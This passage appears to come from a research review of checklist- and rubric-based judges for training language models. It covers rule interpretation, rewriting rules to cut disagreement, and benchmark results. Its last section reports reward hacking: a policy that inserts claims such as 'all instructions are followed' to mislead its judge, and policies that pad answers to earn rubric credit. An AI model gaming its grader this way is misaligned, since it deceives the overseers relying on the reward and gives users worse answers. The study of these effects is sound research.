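A judge's reading of a rule can also depend on which other rules it sees. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave. Each judge saw every rule both alone and within the full list. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and were nearly always more lenient when the judge saw the full list. In one conversation, a reply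 told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke the rule on regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

The stricter verdict can be wrong. A judge that sees only "Be warm" might fail a good factual answer, and courts often read a provision in light of those around it. But a developer who has tested items one at a time can't assume that the judge will interpret them the same way in a list.

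### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to change the text. He et al. had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under all 12 strategies, as a stand-in for 12 different readers. They chose the five rules that these readers disagreed on most and had a smaller model rewrite them.

In the simpler version of the procedure, the smaller model saw three conversations that had caused disagreement and proposed ten rewrites. The system kept the one with the lowest entropy and repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping early when the improvement fell below 0.01. In the other version, the researchers trained the rewriting model with GRPO, using this reward:

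reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original text

The training conversations were hard ones, where at least four of the 12 readers had disagreed with the majority. The table shows the entropy on 5,000 other conversations before and after the best rewrites, all of which came from the GRPO version. The wording is shortened.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
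|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
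| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three rewrites replace a requirement to do something with a requirement to avoid something. Readers could disagree about whether a soup recipe meets the original rule, since it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly meets the new one because it doesn't condone torture. The new version is probably closer to what the author wanted for most conversations. However, a reply that described torture with complete indifference would fail the old rule and might pass the new one. For the last two rules, the low entropy could mean either that readers pass almost every ordinary reply or that they fail almost every one.

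Seven people checked whether the rewrites had substantially changed the meaning. For each of the five rewrites in the table, most of the seven thought it had not. The same was true of only one in five rewrites from the simpler procedure, which had turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers would easily agree on whether a reply follows this rule, since hardly any reply contains a song.

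The similarity term in the GRPO reward gives only limited protection because it compares characters rather than meanings, so adding the word "not" to a rule barely changes the score.

Liao and colleagues extended the procedure to whole lists of rules. Their two best rewritten lists state which rules take priority and which have exemptions. With these lists, a judge's overall verdict came to match its rule-by-rule verdicts in 18% and 21% of conversations where it previously hadn't, and stopped matching in 4%. The researchers say people should check every list the system produces.

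### Agreement on a wrong reading

He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts may still depart from the rulemaker's intent. Their results also show that low entropy depends heavily on which model is judging. The five models reached different verdicts on the equality rule in 94% of conversations. Yet when Qwen2.5-32B applied the 12 strategies to it, the rule was one of the five most stable, with a maximum average entropy of 0.029, so a developer who tested it only on that model would have thought it clear.

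In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clearer wording brings judges' scores closer to people's. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored texts against existing grading guidelines. Han and Kim identified the clauses the judges disagreed about most, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote them without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

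On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The control rewrites left it at 0.57, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts, measured by rank correlation, did not detectably change. It was 0.50 with the original guidelines and 0.49 after the rewrite. It was 0.52 with the control rewrites, though that difference was narrowly inconclusive. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

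An editor that sees only the judges' verdicts can detect that a clause has several readings, but not which one the experts intended. It may therefore choose the wrong one and lead the judges to adopt it too.

Han and Kim also found two judges making the same mistake. One medical criterion passes a reply only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a test reply that consisted entirely of questions. Haiku's explanation correctly described the reply as failing the requirement, but concluded that "the criteria is met". Because the two judges agreed, their entropy on this reply was zero.

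Disagreement is still useful for finding loose wording. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) treats it as a measure of how much a written constitution leaves open to interpretation, not as evidence that any particular reading is wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean. Human-written items could serve the same purpose, given how much better they did in RubricBench.

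### Whether clarification ever ends

Suppose the judges disagree about "kind", and someone adds that a kind message contains no threats. The judges now have to decide what a threat is. "Late payment will have consequences" probably counts, but "I'd hate for this to become a problem" is less clear. A definition of "threat" would use words such as "harm" or "warning", which the judges would also have to interpret. If every sentence needs interpretation, adding a clarifying sentence cannot end the need for it. This is known as the regress argument.

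Instructions about how to interpret an item also need interpreting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote that canons of interpretation "are themselves general rules for the use of language". Hart thought they could reduce uncertainty but not remove it. For example, a judge that follows the Narrow strategy still has to decide what "kind" ordinarily means.

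A yes-or-no verdict on a checklist item can also hide the fact that the grader had to interpret the item. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns of a similar risk when a language model settles a legal question such as whether a ban on vehicles in a park applies to an ambulance. The model can present one contestable reading as fact and obscure the alternatives.

Despite the regress argument, training doesn't need wording that settles every imaginable case. The judge's reading only has to be stable and right for the answers that come up. For example, most landlords never have to define "threat", because their messages don't come close to being one. The rewritten rules still need interpretation, but the 12 simulated readers almost always agreed about 5,000 conversations that weren't used in the rewriting, which suggests that this kind of stability is achievable.

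Decided cases may help a judge reach the right reading, which more definitions alone won't do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* proposes supplementing written principles with human decisions about varied cases, much as courts rely on precedent. If the landlord says reply B is unkind, the judge can grade it without a definition of kindness. To grade other messages, the judge still has to work out which ones are similar to reply B, but that is often easier than starting from the word "kind".

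The gain from examples can be modest. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' chemistry answers against yes/no criteria. When they gave it five human-graded answers as examples, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of 819 verdicts, 54 became correct and 32 became wrong.

The reply also depends on the cases staying much the same. But the policy's answers change during training, and the old examples may give little guidance on some of the new ones.

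### Precise items and faithful items

Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Rules are easier to interpret and enforce, and easier to apply consistently. Standards adapt better to unforeseen situations, and people who disagree about details can still agree to adopt them.

He et al. argue that the right balance depends on what protections exist against misinterpretation. Courts have appeals, precedents and records of what legislators intended. AI training usually has nothing comparable, which makes vague principles riskier and is a reason to prefer precise items. But a precise item can also be wrong, and training usually has no appeal process to correct it.

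Teachers face the same difficulty when grading essays. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) separates ambiguity from what he calls indeterminacy. More information can resolve an ambiguity, whereas a grading scheme is indeterminate when it cannot produce the right grade for every piece of work, however clear its terms are. Published lists for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler cites a collection of more than 50 that was still incomplete. Experienced graders sometimes find an essay brilliant even though it doesn't excel on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them.

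Sadler argues that splitting the criteria further does not solve this, because the relationships between the parts get lost. His evidence comes from conversations with university teachers and from earlier research, not from a controlled comparison. He also grants that grading by overall impression has faults, since a run of excellent essays can lower the grade of an average one that follows.

Under Sadler's demanding test, a list of criteria is sufficient if nobody can find excellent work that falls short on some criterion, or poor work that is strong on all of them. The possible substitutes for "kindly" can be put to the same test.

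| Item | A kind message that fails | An unkind message that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Says "please" | "Hi all, hope you're well! Rent's due Friday. Thanks so much." | "Please remember that late payment will have consequences." |
| Contains no threat | "No worries if you've already paid, but the bank charges me if I'm late, so Friday would really help." (A strict judge might see a warning.) | "Rent is due Friday. I shouldn't have to remind adults of this." |
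| Is kind to the tenants | None, if the judge understands kindness as the landlord does | None, on the same condition |

The item "Says 'please'" fails both halves of the test. It is also specific to one language. As Shan and Shao point out, respectfulness in Japanese and Korean depends on honorific forms and on the relationship between the speakers, so an equivalent of "please" may be a poor indicator of whether a message is respectful.

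Rewording an item to reduce disagreement can make it a worse measure of the intended quality. When four of five judges called reply B unkind, the entropy was 0.72 bits, and the majority was right. If the item becomes "Says 'please'", all five judges correctly answer yes and the entropy falls to zero, but reply B now gets full credit for kindness from every judge instead of from one.

Keeping the broader item has a drawback too. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, a judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no question about factual accuracy. On four graded qualities, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the exact grade only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one grade 85% to 93% of the time. Some of that gap is due to having more grades to choose from.

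A checklist can contain both precise rules and standards. "Names Friday" can be a precise rule because the landlord was precise about the day, while "Is kind to the tenants" can remain a standard. If developers can still ask the landlord, they can supplement that standard with a few messages that the landlord has accepted or rejected. Sadler likewise says that a mixture of examples, definitions and contrasts with other criteria helps people learn to use a criterion.

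## What models gain from training on checklists

Even an imperfect checklist is worth using if it trains the policy to follow instructions better than another reward would. The most detailed evidence comes from three training systems from 2025. Each improved its model on most of the benchmarks its developers tried, but how impressive the gains are depends heavily on what the model is compared with and how the benchmark is graded.

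### The same judge with and without a checklist

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* calls its method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each of the 130,000 WildChat instructions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, acted as the judge and scored both answers from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. Because its scores varied between attempts, the researchers averaged 25 scores for each item. If a program could check an item exactly, they averaged the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score.

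The researchers used the weighted average of the item scores to decide which answer in each pair was better. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO. The landlord's two replies would probably have passed this filter because they differ sharply on length, and reply B, the veiled threat, would have entered the training data as the better answer.

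To find out what the checklist contributed, the researchers also had the 72-billion-parameter model grade answers with almost the same prompt but no checklist. It again gave 25 scores, but for the whole answer. They also trained two more policies using Skywork and ArmoRM, conventional reward models that give each answer a single score.

| Source of the reward | InFoBench | FollowBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
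|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge with a checklist (RLCF) | 84.1 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The InFoBench column gives the percentage of requirements met. The FollowBench and IFEval columns give the percentage of answers that met every requirement, with IFEval scored under its strict rules. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the policy's answer to one from a version of GPT-4.

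Training with the same judge made the policy worse on all five benchmarks without the checklist and better on all five with it, though the gain on IFEval was only 0.1 points (2.3 points under IFEval's looser rules, which tidy up the answer before checking it). The larger model's knowledge can't account for the difference, since both policies learned from the same larger model. A third policy, which only imitated the larger model's answers, scored 73.5 on InFoBench.

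In one example, a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" Without a checklist, the judge gave both a good translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages a score of 100. With checklist items on whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, the judge gave the good translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program written for this checklist gave both answers 100, so here the judge's scores made up for the program's mistake.

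The results on other benchmarks are less favourable to checklists. Skywork beat RLCF by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval. After a correction for AlpacaEval's bias towards long answers, Skywork still led by 41.5 to 37.1, and two other methods were also ahead of RLCF. On InFoBench, ArmoRM came within 0.6 points of RLCF. But RLCF didn't make the policy worse on any measure in the study, whereas both reward models lowered the scores on FollowBench and IFEval.

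RLCF also helped less with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It raised the FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8. RLCF without the checking programs reached 55.3, so the programs lowered the score on this model.

The programs had a puzzling effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct too. The policy scored 64.0 with them and 68.7 without them on FollowBench's format constraints, where programs should be most useful. It scored 66.4 with them and 55.2 without them on content constraints, which programs can rarely check. The researchers take the strong content score as a sign that checklists teach a policy to attend to the whole instruction. But that doesn't explain why the gain disappeared without the programs, and some of the pattern may be due to chance.

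The quality of the checklist items mattered on some benchmarks but not others. Training on checklists written from the instruction alone gave an InFoBench score of 84.3, slightly higher than training on candidate-based checklists. On FollowBench it gave a score of 72.8, a gain about a third as large as the candidate-based one, and on IFEval it lowered the score to 69.5.

A grader's accuracy on finished answers was a poor guide to how well it trained the policy. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, Skywork was right on 98.1% of the reasoning pairs and 93.0% of the safety pairs, while the checklists were right on 88.5% and 71.4%. Yet the policy trained with checklists followed detailed instructions better than the one trained with Skywork. RubricBench and similar comparisons also rely on pairs of finished answers, so their results may be less informative about training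 than they seem.

The grading took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about three hours for the DPO training. Cutting the number of scores per item from 25 to 5 reduced the grading time to 40 hours and made little difference to results on IFEval or InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains became less consistent, especially for constraints on content and situation. The researchers suggest that averaging many scores matters most for difficult, ambiguous constraints, where a judge is presumably least sure what the item means.

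### Adding up the items or judging them together

Gunjal and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using about 20,000 medical prompts in one experiment and about 20,000 scientific prompts in another. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In one setup, GPT-4o-mini judged each rubric item separately, and a formula added up the results. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10.

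The researchers tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and the scientific ones on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o generated the case-specific rubrics in this table with access to a reference answer for each question.

| Reward during training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| One score, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
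| One score, comparing with the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four general items, added up | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Case-specific items, added up | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Case-specific items, one score | 31.9 | 36.6 |

Giving the judge the whole rubric worked better than adding up its verdicts on individual items. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics instead of GPT-4o, the gap was 5.5 points on HealthBench and 5.3 on GPQA Diamond. The scientific results are noisy, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points across four runs, but the whole-rubric method scored higher in all four comparisons.

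This complicates the idea that written items keep training to the intended reading, because the arrangement that worked better leaves more to the judge. The formula used the same weights for every question: 1 for Essential items, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.8 for Pitfall. A judge with the whole rubric can decide that an item matters less in a particular case. It could also mark down reply B for the threat, though nothing on the landlord's list forbids one. But it can misjudge what matters, and a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't show which item the answer lost points on.

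This result is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that judges are more accurate when they check items one at a time, because accurate verdicts on individual items can still combine into a poor measure of the whole answer.

The best rubric policy did 28% better on HealthBench than the policy whose judge had no rubric, but only 1% better than the policy whose judge simply saw the reference answer. Much of the rubric's value may therefore come from the information in the reference answer. A policy trained with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from a reference scored 35.9% on HealthBench, compared with 32.4% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics without one. Without references, it mattered little which model wrote the rubrics, and even those from Qwen-7B-Instruct, the smallest generator, led to a score of 31.9%.

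Rubrics helped weak judges most. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, but with the 14-billion-parameter version it added only 0.1 points. Importance weights seem to have contributed little. In a separate test where the judge gave a single score, removing them changed the result from 37.2 to 37.6.

### Training the judge on human verdicts

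Both of those systems used off-the-shelf judges. *AdvancedIF*, which Meta published in November 2025, describes a benchmark and a training method called Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL). RIFL also trains the rubric generator and the judge.

The benchmark contains 1,645 conversations. For each one, the same human expert wrote the prompt and up to 20 checklist items for the final reply, which the researchers say keeps the items close to what the user wanted. Of the three systems, this one comes closest to having the checklist written by the person who wants the answer. However, the experts were writing test material and had no real need for the answers. They also avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the instructions that are easiest to misread.

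The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert-written checklists, then used it to write the items for the training prompts. They measured its agreement with other expert lists by F1, which combines the share of its items that experts also wrote with the share of the experts' items that it found. Training raised its F1 from 0.639 to 0.790, where 1 is a perfect match.

The judge was also based on Llama 4 Maverick. To train it, annotators marked model answers item by item and gave a reason for each verdict. The judge first learned to imitate these verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained on about 14,000 more, with a reward for each verdict that matched the expert's. Its F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without special training.

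An F1 of 0.728 still leaves many wrong verdicts, and RIFL's all-or-nothing reward magnifies their effect. Training on this reward still raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF from 51.4 to 58.1, with the largest gain, 9.1 points, on following system prompts. Its score also rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, and from 89.9 to 90.0 on IFEval. These figures compare the model only with its version before RIFL training, so they don't show whether RIFL helped more than training with a judge that had no checklist items.

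The paper's comparison of reward rules is less reliable than its averages make it look. The reported average for the policy trained on a blend of the all-or-nothing reward and the share of items met is 55.7, but its scores in the three categories average 52.8, which would put the blend last instead of second. Oddly, the policy trained on the share of items met fell from 60.7 to 49.8 on single-turn prompts but rose from 51.0 to 64.4 on multi-turn prompts. The all-or-nothing reward has the highest average with either figure for the blend.

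### A general rubric and one written for the case

Simply having a rubric is not enough to improve a model. In the medical experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a rubric of four general items, on correctness, completeness, concision and practical help, did no better than having no rubric.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACTREVIEW*, separated the two possibilities more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on two tasks in reviewing scientific papers, stating a weakness and suggesting how to fix it. After ordinary fine-tuning, they continued training with GRPO under three different rewards. GPT-5.4 scored the results.

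| Further training | Stating weaknesses | Suggesting revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| General rubric for the task | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Rubric for the specific case | 69.3 | 73.4 |

Training with the general rubric gave worse results than training without a rubric, and barely different results from no further training. This is probably because almost any fluent review can satisfy a general item such as "gives specific suggestions", so the item barely helps separate good reviews from bad ones. A rubric written for a specific paper can include which experiment is missing and where in the paper it belongs.

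The case-specific rubric had other advantages, though, because GPT-5.4 wrote it after seeing two reference answers and several attempts by the fine-tuned model. The references drew on plans stated in the paper's replies to its reviewers. If the judge without a rubric had none of this, part of the 4-to-5-point difference comes from extra information, as it may in the medical experiment.

GPT-5.4 also wrote the rubrics, awarded most of the reward and scored this comparison, so the winning policy may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 rates highly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this risk and had people judge the finished system on 200 cases. Counting ties as half a win, the annotators preferred its output to GPT-5.1's 55% of the time for weaknesses and 57% for suggestions. These results support the system as a whole, but the annotators did not compare the policies trained on the different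 rewards.

Two other papers from 2026 change only the source of the case-specific rubrics used in training. *Rubricon* trained Qwen3.5-9B separately on its own rubrics and on rubrics from a version of RRD, the method that splits broad items into narrower ones. The model trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored higher on unseen HealthBench questions at every checkpoint. The test used expert-written rubric items, but the model that applied them, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, had also been the judge during training.

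*RubricArmor* (2026) used 2,000 WildChat prompts to train three small policies on rubrics from several generators. Rubrics from every generator improved all three policies on two general benchmarks, BiGGen-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. RubricArmor strengthens its own rubrics by searching for bad answers that pass them. Judges often favour longer or more heavily formatted answers, but the gains from these rubrics apparently did not come from added length or formatting.

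### A small run and a second judge

A small experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch is the easiest place to examine how much of a gain comes from the policy and how much from its judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 single-turn prompts from AdvancedIF and kept 81 for validation. Experts wrote the rubric items, so no rubric generator could have misread the instructions. Gemini 3 Flash judged each answer against the items, and the reward was the weighted share of items the answer met. The judging cost about $12.

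The judge's average score for answers to the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The researchers tested the policy on the validation prompts ten times during the run and chose the version with the highest score. That version scored 0.795, up from 0.756 before training, and the number of answers that met every item rose from 21 to 30.

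Choosing the best of ten versions exaggerates the gain. Even if all ten were equally good, one would score highest by chance, and here the winner's final score came from the same prompts used to choose it. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this and treat the result as descriptive.

They then generated new answers from the original policy and the chosen version, and had GPT-5.4-mini grade both sets. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The policy may have learned something that raises only Gemini's scores. The drop could also be due to chance or to the new answers, since the check changed both the answers and the judge.

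The items that improved most in this run concerned style, phrasing and format, while some items on content and facts remained unmet. A policy's format can improve without the policy getting any better at interpreting requests. Still, the chosen version's validation answers were a third shorter than before, so its gains did not come from writing more.

### When the test is also a checklist

InFoBench, FollowBench, HealthBench, MultiChallenge and AdvancedIF all use a model to check answers against written requirements. A policy trained with a checklist has already been trained on this kind of grading. Its score may rise because it reads instructions better, or because it has learned to write answers in which a judge can easily find each required item, such as a greeting and a "please" in the landlord's reminder.

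IFEval is a useful contrast because programs check its answers, so an appealing presentation does not raise the score. The table gives the change in each score after training, in points.

| Training | Checklist graded by a model | IFEval, checked by programs |
|---|---|---|
| RLCF | InFoBench +6.0, FollowBench +3.9 | +0.1 (strict), +2.3 (loose) |
| RIFL | AdvancedIF +6.7, MultiChallenge +2.9 | +0.1 |
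| Rao and Callison-Burch | AdvancedIF prompts +3.9 | No significant change |

The pattern fits the less flattering explanation but doesn't establish it. Llama 4 Maverick started at 89.9 on IFEval, so it had little room to improve. IFEval also tests mechanical requirements, which are rarely open to misreading, so a policy that had become much better at working out what users mean might gain nothing on this benchmark.

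Other evidence suggests that models learn more from checklists than how to pass checklist tests. RLCF improved scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where the judges compared whole answers without a checklist. Its gain on Arena-Hard rose from 3.3 points to 5.6 after a correction for style. Meta used a version of Llama as the judge when training with RIFL and o3-mini as the judge when testing, so quirks of the Llama judge probably don't explain RIFL's gain. Training with a judge that had no checklist also produced lower scores than RLCF on every benchmark in the table, which is hard to explain if checklists teach models only how to pass such tests.

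The experiments give good evidence that checklists help a policy meet more of the requirements that someone has written down. The evidence that they bring a policy closer to what the writer meant is weaker, because in none of these experiments did the people who wrote the instructions judge the trained policy's answers. AdvancedIF comes closest, because the people who wrote the prompts also wrote the checklist items, but a model decides whether an answer meets them.

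### Rubrics in released models

According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models for hard-to-verify tasks with "rubric-guided RL data" and a judge that evaluates answers by reasoning about them. The report says the judge scores robustly with a small set of human annotations, but its description of this step doesn't give figures for how much the rubrics contributed or explain who wrote them.

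DeepSeek applied this method to specialist models for different domains, then trained the final model to match the outputs of more than ten specialists. If the final model has a strange habit, developers would have to work out which specialist it came from before they could look for the rubric item that rewarded it.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a less specific approach. Its general training aims at correctness (including following instructions), "emotional intelligence", and quality in particular tasks such as writing and translation. The rewards come from fixed rules, reward models that give a single score, and language models that produce "scalar or structured evaluations". The structured evaluations might well use rubrics, but the paper doesn't mention any when describing this training. The developers also added replies written by human experts, because policies trained only on model-written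 text tended to become verbose and formulaic.

Shan and Shao include GLM-5 among the models trained with rubric-like criteria, but those criteria may have been broad goals, like the ones that helped the policies in *ACTREVIEW* so little, rather than a list written for each instruction.

Unlike the three research systems, DeepSeek's design also uses the policy as the judge, and training improves its writing and its judging together. A model that takes "kindly" to mean an effusive greeting would therefore write one and approve of it. The human annotations could correct this misreading, but only if they included a similar case.

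## How models learn to satisfy the checklist and miss its purpose

A policy trained against a checklist for long enough can learn to earn credit without doing what the checklist's designers wanted to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a policy might learn to send messages like reply B, the veiled threat, because they pass every item on the landlord's list. Reward hacking occurred in early experiments with two of the training systems described in the previous section.

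### Answers written for the judge

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* includes a universal requirement to address the request directly, in response to policies that wrote overviews instead of answers. When asked for a reminder, a policy could apparently earn about as much credit by describing a good one as by writing it.

The policy in *AdvancedIF* learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. In one example, a kindergarten teacher asked for five jokes about numbers. The policy followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, rewrote the second joke, and then repeated the whole set. The researchers added two items to every rubric, requiring that the response be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations and that it end with a complete sentence. With these items in place, the policy wrote only the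 five jokes, but the jokes were no better. In one, the answer to what has three apples and is happy was "A trio of tasty treats".

Training the judge on human verdicts also helped. Another prompt asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed party with only five exclamation marks. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation marks in the reply, and rewrote the text repeatedly. With the trained judge, the policy wrote a single clean invitation with ten exclamation marks. The trained judge stopped the policy from trying to show in its reply that it had complied, but did not teach it to follow the instruction.

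Anyone who reads a few of these answers can spot the trick and add a checklist item that penalizes it, but other reward hacking looks like ordinary good work.

### New credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, developed a way to measure the less visible kind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO separately on medical and scientific questions, using machine-written rubrics from the RubricHub collection. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 was not used in training.

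On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of items in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In science, the weak judge wrongly failed only 4.4% of items but wrongly passed 19.8%, which is the more harmful mistake in training.

The researchers compared the policy's answers every 25 training steps. An item is newly credited if the training judge passes it now but failed it at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

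exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited items

Suppose the policy's reminder to the tenants changes between two checks, and the new version ends with "Late payment will have consequences."

| Item | Weight | Judge, earlier | Judge, now | Panel, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that rent is due on Friday | 100 | No | Yes | All accept |
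| Is under 80 words | 60 | Yes | Yes | All accept |
| Greets the tenants and says please | 40 | No | Yes | All accept |
| Does not contain the words "late fee" | 80 | Yes | Yes | All accept |
| Does not hint at penalties | 80 | No | Yes | All reject |

The newly credited items weigh 100 + 40 + 80 = 220, and the panel rejects the one worth 80, so the rate is 80 ÷ 220, or 36%. A credit counts as wrong only if every panel member rejects it, so the rate would have been zero if one member had accepted that item.

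With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine with the weak judge, larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at exploiting its judge, because an erratic judge may fail an item at one check and pass it at the next when the answer has hardly changed. Once real progress slows, these flips make up more of the new credit. But the total rewards from the weak judge and the panel also diverged. In medicine, the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. By the panel's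 scores, training with the weak judge still improved the policy overall, but the later part of the training brought no further gain.

### Three kinds of misjudgement

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited items. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of why the judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups.

| Mistake | Share of cases (%) | How it might happen with the landlord's reminder |
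|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of what an item requires | 36.0 | The item requires a greeting and a "please", and the message has only a greeting |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6 | The item requires the message to name Friday, and the judge infers it from "the usual day" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4 | The item requires the due date, and the message only discusses rent in general |

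The most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was accepting a response that met only one of an item's two requirements. Splitting such items into atomic ones before training should remove many of these loopholes.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect basic limits of grading with rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. However, they had told GPT-5.4 to leave the subject matter out of its explanations, which may have made different mistakes look alike.

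### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

A stronger judge does not fix the study's second kind of failure. The researchers had the three panel models compare answers from the original policy and the policy trained with the strong judge on 500 medical prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

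When the panel judged without the rubric, it also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers covered more but did worse on everything else. Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics explain this. They classified 12,956 rubric items as presence items, which reward an answer for containing something, or absence items, which require it to be correct or to avoid something. Presence items carried 90.2% of the weight and absence items 8.6%.

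| Type of item | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presence items | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
| Specific factual statements | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| All absence items | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

The largest improvement shown is in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. Average answer length grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence items tended to be longer, but meeting absence items was unrelated to length.

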